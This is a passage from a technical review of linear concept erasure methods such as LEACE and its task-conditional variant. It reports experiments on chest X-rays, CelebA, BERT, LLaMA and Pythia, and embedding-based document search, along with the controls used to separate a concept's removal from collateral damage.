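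Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For comparisons in the opposite direction, 1 + β replaces 1 − β. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, the two values are 0.76 and 0.98, whereas both would be 0.92 without the shift. When β is positive, the comparisons that become harder are also the more common of the two.

### Erasing within each task label

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) equalises the concept's class means separately for examples with T = 0 and T = 1. It applies ordinary LEACE to a concept with two columns, one for each label. The column for label t contains Z minus its average among examples with that label, and 0 for all other examples. The covariance of X with this column is the within-label covariance of X and Z multiplied by the label's share of the data, so setting it to zero gives guardedness within the label.

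Fitting TC-LEACE requires both the concept label Z and the task label T for every example, but the resulting affine map needs neither when applied to new vectors. The map deletes at most two dimensions, compared with at most one for LEACE. Across the whole dataset, the edited vectors still covary with Z. This covariance equals their covariance with T multiplied by the difference in the frequency of Z between the two task labels. TC-LEACE therefore doesn't guarantee global linear guardedness, and it hides only the information about the concept that the task label doesn't already reveal.

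*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The 768-dimensional representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The table reports AUROCs on patients whose data was not used to fit the erasers or probes. The last two rows measure how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

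| Measurement | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, better of linear attacker and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear reader's loss. The neural network lost little under either edit, so most of the diagnostic information was still there after LEACE. A linear reader could no longer use it. Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attacks, and TC-LEACE left the stronger attack about as successful as before.

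An ordinary audit would have missed the leak, because the attack on the LEACE vectors scored 0.804 when it wasn't given the diagnosis, less than the 0.886 achieved by guessing a tube from the diagnosis alone.

Some of the linear leakage came from sampling error, because the data used to fit the eraser included only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the vectors to be released, the linear attack's scores within the two diagnoses fell to 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE but stayed at 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, as expected from the theorem. Linear readers refitted on SPLINCE vectors scored within 0.009 of those refitted on LEACE vectors.

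Subtracting the global mean difference with the true tube label, as a label-aware edit does, made tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. A neural network detected them with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.877 on the original vectors. Part of the global difference was due to the diagnosis, so subtracting it introduced a new difference between patients with and without tubes who had the same diagnosis.

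The researchers used CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings", to test how the benefit depends on the association. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one as the task and one as the concept, with |β| between 0 and 0.684, on four image models. For a linear reader, LEACE lowered AUROC in comparisons between the two concept groups by an average of 0.011 to 0.014. TC-LEACE reduced this loss to between 0.004 and 0.007. The formula for Φ, applied to measurements from before the erasure, predicted the LEACE loss with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96 across pairs, so one can estimate the loss in advance.

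Nearly all of the benefit came from the third of pairs with the strongest association, where the loss fell by about two thirds. In the middle third, TC-LEACE made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, by 0.0003 to 0.0009. The paper suggests that this is because TC-LEACE deletes a second direction, and when there is almost no association, the benefit is too small to offset the harm. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for twelve tests, with adjusted p-values between 0.056 and 0.109.

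The theorem and the method cover only tasks and concepts with two values each. With more task labels, the conflict is no longer inevitable. The covariance between X and Z is the average covariance within task labels plus a part due to differences between labels. With two labels, the second part is a product of two differences, so it is zero only if one of them is. With three equally common labels, a feature could average 1, −2 and 1 while the frequency of the concept is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The positive and negative terms cancel, so the feature can satisfy both kinds of guardedness and still help predict the task.

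The columns of TC-LEACE extend easily to m task labels and k concept classes, but the eraser may then have to delete up to m(k − 1) dimensions instead of k − 1. For gender and 28 professions, that is up to 28 dimensions instead of one. For 18 parts of speech and 28 task labels, it is up to 476 of 768 dimensions. Every combination of class and label also needs enough examples to estimate its mean.

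## What experiments show about the damage

The tests of SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE used tasks with their own labels. When researchers erase a concept to find out whether a language model uses it, the task is usually the model's own word prediction, and damage is harder to measure. Accuracy can fall because the model relied on the concept, because the edit also removed other information, or because later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. Only the first cause means that the model uses the concept, and researchers can't identify the cause from the drop in accuracy alone.

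*Amnesic Probing* introduced two controls for this. One deletes the same number of random directions, to show how much performance drops from losing that many dimensions of any kind. The other gives the correct label back to the model after erasure. If the missing concept alone caused the drop in accuracy, accuracy should return to roughly its original level.

### Erasing part of speech from one layer

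In 2023, *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT. The researchers erased 18 tags from a single layer, ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and measured how well BERT still predicted the words. The LEACE edit changed the predictions only mildly up to layer 8 and had its largest effect in layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect in layer 6.

INLP and LEACE would therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. The INLP result is harder to trust because INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted only 17. Linear probes predict the tags best from earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect isn't necessarily the one where the model depends on it most.

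Editing one layer can also make a model seem to use a concept less than it does, because later layers may recover the concept, as they did in the astronomy model.

### Scrubbing every layer

Concept scrubbing deals with this by applying an eraser to the input of every layer. *LEACE* tested it on seven open language models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. The researchers fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text similar to each family's training data and tested on another 4.2 million. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels.

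The table gives the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without the context.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
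| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech with LEACE multiplied the models' loss in bits by 2.5 to 5.6, while deleting a random subspace of the same rank barely raised it. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

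Some of the scores are too high to be explained by missing information alone. A predictor with no information about the context can still use token frequencies, and it scores 2.66 bits per byte on the Pythia text. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this after LEACE, and all seven models did worse than their token-frequency baseline after SAL. The later layers must therefore be responding badly to unfamiliar inputs.

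The difference between LEACE and SAL also points to distorted inputs. The researchers attributed it to greater collateral damage from SAL, and noted that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. In the first layer, the two erasers differ only in what they put in the deleted coordinates. From the second layer on, they also operate on different vectors.

For LLaMA 7B, SAL added 2.55 bits and LEACE added 1.04. The difference of about 1.5 bits comes from the choice of edit. Even LEACE's 1.04 bits don't cleanly measure the concept's importance, because the smallest affine edit can still remove or distort other information. Part of speech is a very broad concept, and the researchers called for tests on much narrower ones.

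### Why a random subspace is a weak control

A random subspace has the same rank as the eraser, but deleting it does not change the vectors by the same amount. On average, deleting r random dimensions from d-dimensional vectors removes r/d of the total variance, whatever the covariance matrix. For 17 dimensions, that is 2.2% in Pythia 160M, where d is 768, and 0.4% in LLaMA 7B, where d is 4,096. Pythia 160M was also the only model in which random deletion added more than 0.02 bits.

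A concept may lie along directions with far more variance than average. Deleting it is then a much larger edit than deleting random directions, and the size of the edit could harm the model's performance even if the model never used the concept. Finding that random deletions do no harm does not rule this out.

An eraser fitted to shuffled labels gives a more demanding comparison. The sample means of random classes differ most along the directions in which the vectors vary most, so such an eraser tends to delete those directions. For example, if 10 of 768 uncorrelated coordinates have variance 100 and the others have variance 1, the variance averages 2.3 along a random direction but more than 50 along the difference between two shuffled class means. Even this control can be too weak if the real concept lies along directions with still more variance, so it is better to match the size of the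 edit directly.

### Three erasers under both controls

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* applied both controls to BERT. The study erased grammatical relations and fine and coarse parts of speech from English text. The table shows how often, in a single run, BERT predicted the right word when that word was in its input. Each random control deleted as many directions as the method above it.

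| Edit | Grammatical relation (41 classes) | Fine part of speech (45 classes) | Coarse part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
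| Random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

Mean projection and LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy more than random deletions did for all three properties. The results were similar when the word was hidden from BERT. Accuracy was then 57.0% without an edit and fell to 48.2%, 37.6% or 50.4%, depending on which property LEACE erased, while random deletions lowered it by less than half a point.

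INLP fails the control for the first two properties, where deleting random directions did even more harm. But the control matches the number of directions deleted, not the loss of rank. INLP deleted 779 and 765 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, but because those directions overlap, the measured rank fell by only 629 and 617. Deleting 779 random directions leaves nothing, and deleting 765 leaves three dimensions. The average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors is consistent with this difference. It was −0.04 and 0.05 after the random deletions and 0.31 and 0.37 after INLP.

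A random control with INLP's actual rank would have kept more than 100 dimensions and might have preserved more accuracy than INLP did. INLP's edit is still too large to reveal much about grammar, but these two failures do not prove that its directions are no better than random. In the original 2021 experiments, INLP passed the control for fine parts of speech, where accuracy was 12.3% after INLP and 56.5% after random deletion.

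Mean projection and LEACE delete the same subspace, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the replacement values. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, so about half of the loss from mean projection was not due to the missing information. For fine parts of speech the losses were 28.7 and 23.2 points, and for coarse parts of speech 7.3 and 3.9.

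The random controls for LEACE again made smaller edits than LEACE did. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after the controls, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 after LEACE. Some of the loss from LEACE may therefore still be due to the size of the edit.

Erasure reduced accuracy most for grammatical words, as one would expect from an edit that removes grammar. After LEACE erased the coarse tags, accuracy fell from 88% to 21% for determiners such as "the" and from 80% to 20% for conjunctions, but it did not fall for nouns or verbs. INLP also lowered accuracy by 16 points for nouns and 10 for verbs. But judging by the percentages, some categories probably contained only a handful of test words.

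### Giving the label back

When BERT received the correct labels again after INLP, its accuracy rose to 87.1% for grammatical relations, 92.2% for fine parts of speech and 96.6% for coarse ones. After mean projection or LEACE, it reached between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties. So in erasing grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, INLP also removed something that the labels could not replace.

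Restoring the label is also an imperfect control, because it can provide information the model never had. With the label restored, all the scores after mean projection and LEACE are above the original 94.1%. When BERT could not see the word, the labels raised accuracy to between 62% and 67% for every method, compared with 57% in the unedited model. The label "determiner", for example, leaves few candidates for a hidden word, and this help can outweigh damage to other information.

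This control also used a different setup from the random control. BERT's output layer has no weights for extra label inputs, so the study replaced it with a plain linear layer. Without the labels, accuracy in this setup was below 6% for every method, far lower than in the table above. The increases of more than 80 points therefore cannot be compared with the earlier losses.

If the new layer is refitted, accuracy should in theory be almost the same after mean projection and LEACE, because both leave the same linear features. Their final scores differed by less than 0.2 points.

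### When erasure improves the result

In document search, the concept is often a nuisance, so removing it should improve the results. That improvement can hide collateral damage.

Embedding models turn whole texts into vectors. In these vectors, a German summary of a court case may be closer to another German text than to the Italian summary of the same case. Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models, using LEACE to erase the language or source.

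Their largest gains came from summaries of Swiss court decisions. The rise from 0.18 to 0.83 reported in the background section was for German and Italian summaries with a model called E5-large. Between French and Italian, the matching summary was the top result in 98.3% of searches, up from 83.1%. Erasing the source also helped group bills, executive orders and newspaper articles by topic. Purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster, rose for all ten models, for example from 0.334 to 0.481 with MPNet.

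The gain in search tended to be larger when the nuisance was more dominant. Across datasets and models, the gain correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. On the Swiss summaries in German and French, this component separated the two languages almost exactly.

Fan and colleagues applied fitted erasers to unrelated search and similarity tasks to look for hidden damage. Search scores, which mostly run from 0 to 1, never fell by more than about 0.01. But each eraser was fitted to two sources and deleted only one direction, so the test cannot show what happens with many classes.

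Fan and colleagues also tested pairs of English news articles from dozens of outlets, treating each outlet as a class. Most outlets had only a few articles, and erasing the outlet did not improve search. This fits the theory, since rare classes have noisy means and erasing each class can remove a dimension. Alternatively, the outlet may have distorted these searches less than language distorted the others. They suggest merging similar outlets into broader groups before erasure.

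### Deleting more dimensions than necessary

Kiepura and colleagues varied the number of deleted dimensions, using six document collections and ten embedding models. They fitted each eraser on one part of a collection and tested it on the rest. The table shows results for E5-small, whose vectors have 384 coordinates, on Swiss court summaries in three languages. The probe columns give the AUROC for recognising the language, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is the share of searches that return the matching summary in the first ten results.

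| Edit | Dimensions deleted | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 |
| First principal component | 1 | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.897 |
| First two principal components | 2 | 0.634 | not reported | 0.968 |
| LEACE with language labels | 2 | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| First 22 or 23 principal components | 22–23 | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
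| LEACE with autoencoder coordinates | 32 | 0.616 | 0.838 | 0.914 |

The means of three languages span a two-dimensional subspace, and the first two principal components contain 99% of it. Deleting the second component as well as the first therefore hid the language better and improved search. Deleting twenty more hardly changed the linear probe's score but made search worse than deleting only one. The broader edits made the language harder to predict with the neural network, so they may be worth the worse search to someone who wants protection against nonlinear probes.

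The damage was greater when the task was to group documents by topic. On a collection of bills, executive orders and news articles, purity was 0.242 without an edit and 0.352 after LEACE with the true sources. Deleting the first 20 or 21 principal components gave a purity of 0.215, which is lower than without an edit, so the deletion did more harm than good.

### An eraser fitted to continuous coordinates

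In the last row of the table, the erased concept is made up of real numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. Kiepura and colleagues selected the 32 of these directions whose activity best matched automatic clusters of the documents. They gave LEACE each document's coordinates along these directions as 32 concept columns. The erasure rank was 32, as theory predicts when the columns of Σ_XZ are linearly independent.

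If the columns of D are the selected directions, then Z = DᵀX and

Σ_XZ = Σ_XX D.

LEACE must delete the span of Σ_XX D, which usually differs from the span of D. In the experiment, deleting the 32 selected directions with an orthogonal projection left the linear probe's score at 0.998, while deleting the span of Σ_XX D the same way lowered it to 0.616, the same score as after LEACE.

Even the edit that failed to hide the language raised the share of successful searches from 0.492 to 0.894. Giving LEACE coordinates along 32 random directions raised the share to 0.923, slightly higher than with the selected directions, although the linear probe still scored 0.819. Random directions may work well because multiplying them by Σ_XX turns them towards the directions of greatest variance, which in this collection contain information about the language.

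### Matching the size of the edit

To separate the effect of the chosen directions from the effect of the edit's size, Kiepura and colleagues measured the mean squared edit as a share of the total variance. For the autoencoder edit on the Swiss summaries, it was 36%. They compared this edit with one of the same size, made by deleting the top 22 or 23 principal components. This is a stronger control than a random subspace of equal rank because it moves the vectors as far as the autoencoder edit does.

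When the edits were the same size, the principal components hid the language slightly better than the autoencoder edit (linear probe scores of 0.600 and 0.616) but harmed search more. The autoencoder edit therefore hid the language better than a single principal component largely because it changed more of the vector.

Kiepura and colleagues also applied their erasers, without refitting, to five unrelated legal search tasks. These tasks gain little from removing the original nuisance, so a fall in their scores is a clearer sign of collateral damage. The autoencoder edit lowered the average score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.007 to 0.020. Deleting principal components matched for size lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017. Deleting only a few dimensions generally had small effects, and the losses grew as more principal components were deleted.

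Fan and colleagues had found that deleting just the first principal component severely lowered scores on the same five tasks. The disagreement is hard to explain, because both studies fitted edits to policy documents and Supreme Court summaries and used the embedding model MiniLM.

### Does the number of classes itself cause damage?

None of these studies varies only the number of classes. Kiepura and colleagues warn that comparing their two-class and three-class settings cannot isolate the effect of that number, because the settings use different documents and search collections. After LEACE with the true labels, the share of successful searches was 0.964 for German and French, 0.957 for German and Italian, 1.000 for French and Italian, and 0.969 for all three languages together. The choice of languages made a larger difference here than the move from two languages to three.

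The closest comparison is between the two sets of part-of-speech tags in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, which were tested with the same model and word-prediction task. Erasing 12 coarse classes with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing 45 fine ones lowered it by 23.2 points. But the fine tags also contain more grammatical information, which BERT may have been using. Erasing grammatical relations, which have 41 classes, lowered accuracy by only 7.3 points, so the number of deleted dimensions cannot be the only cause of the losses.

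Changing the number of real classes always changes the concept too. Researchers could avoid this by assigning the same examples at random to 2, 12, 45 or 400 classes and fitting an eraser each time. The random labels would not represent any concept, so any fall in the model's performance would be collateral damage.
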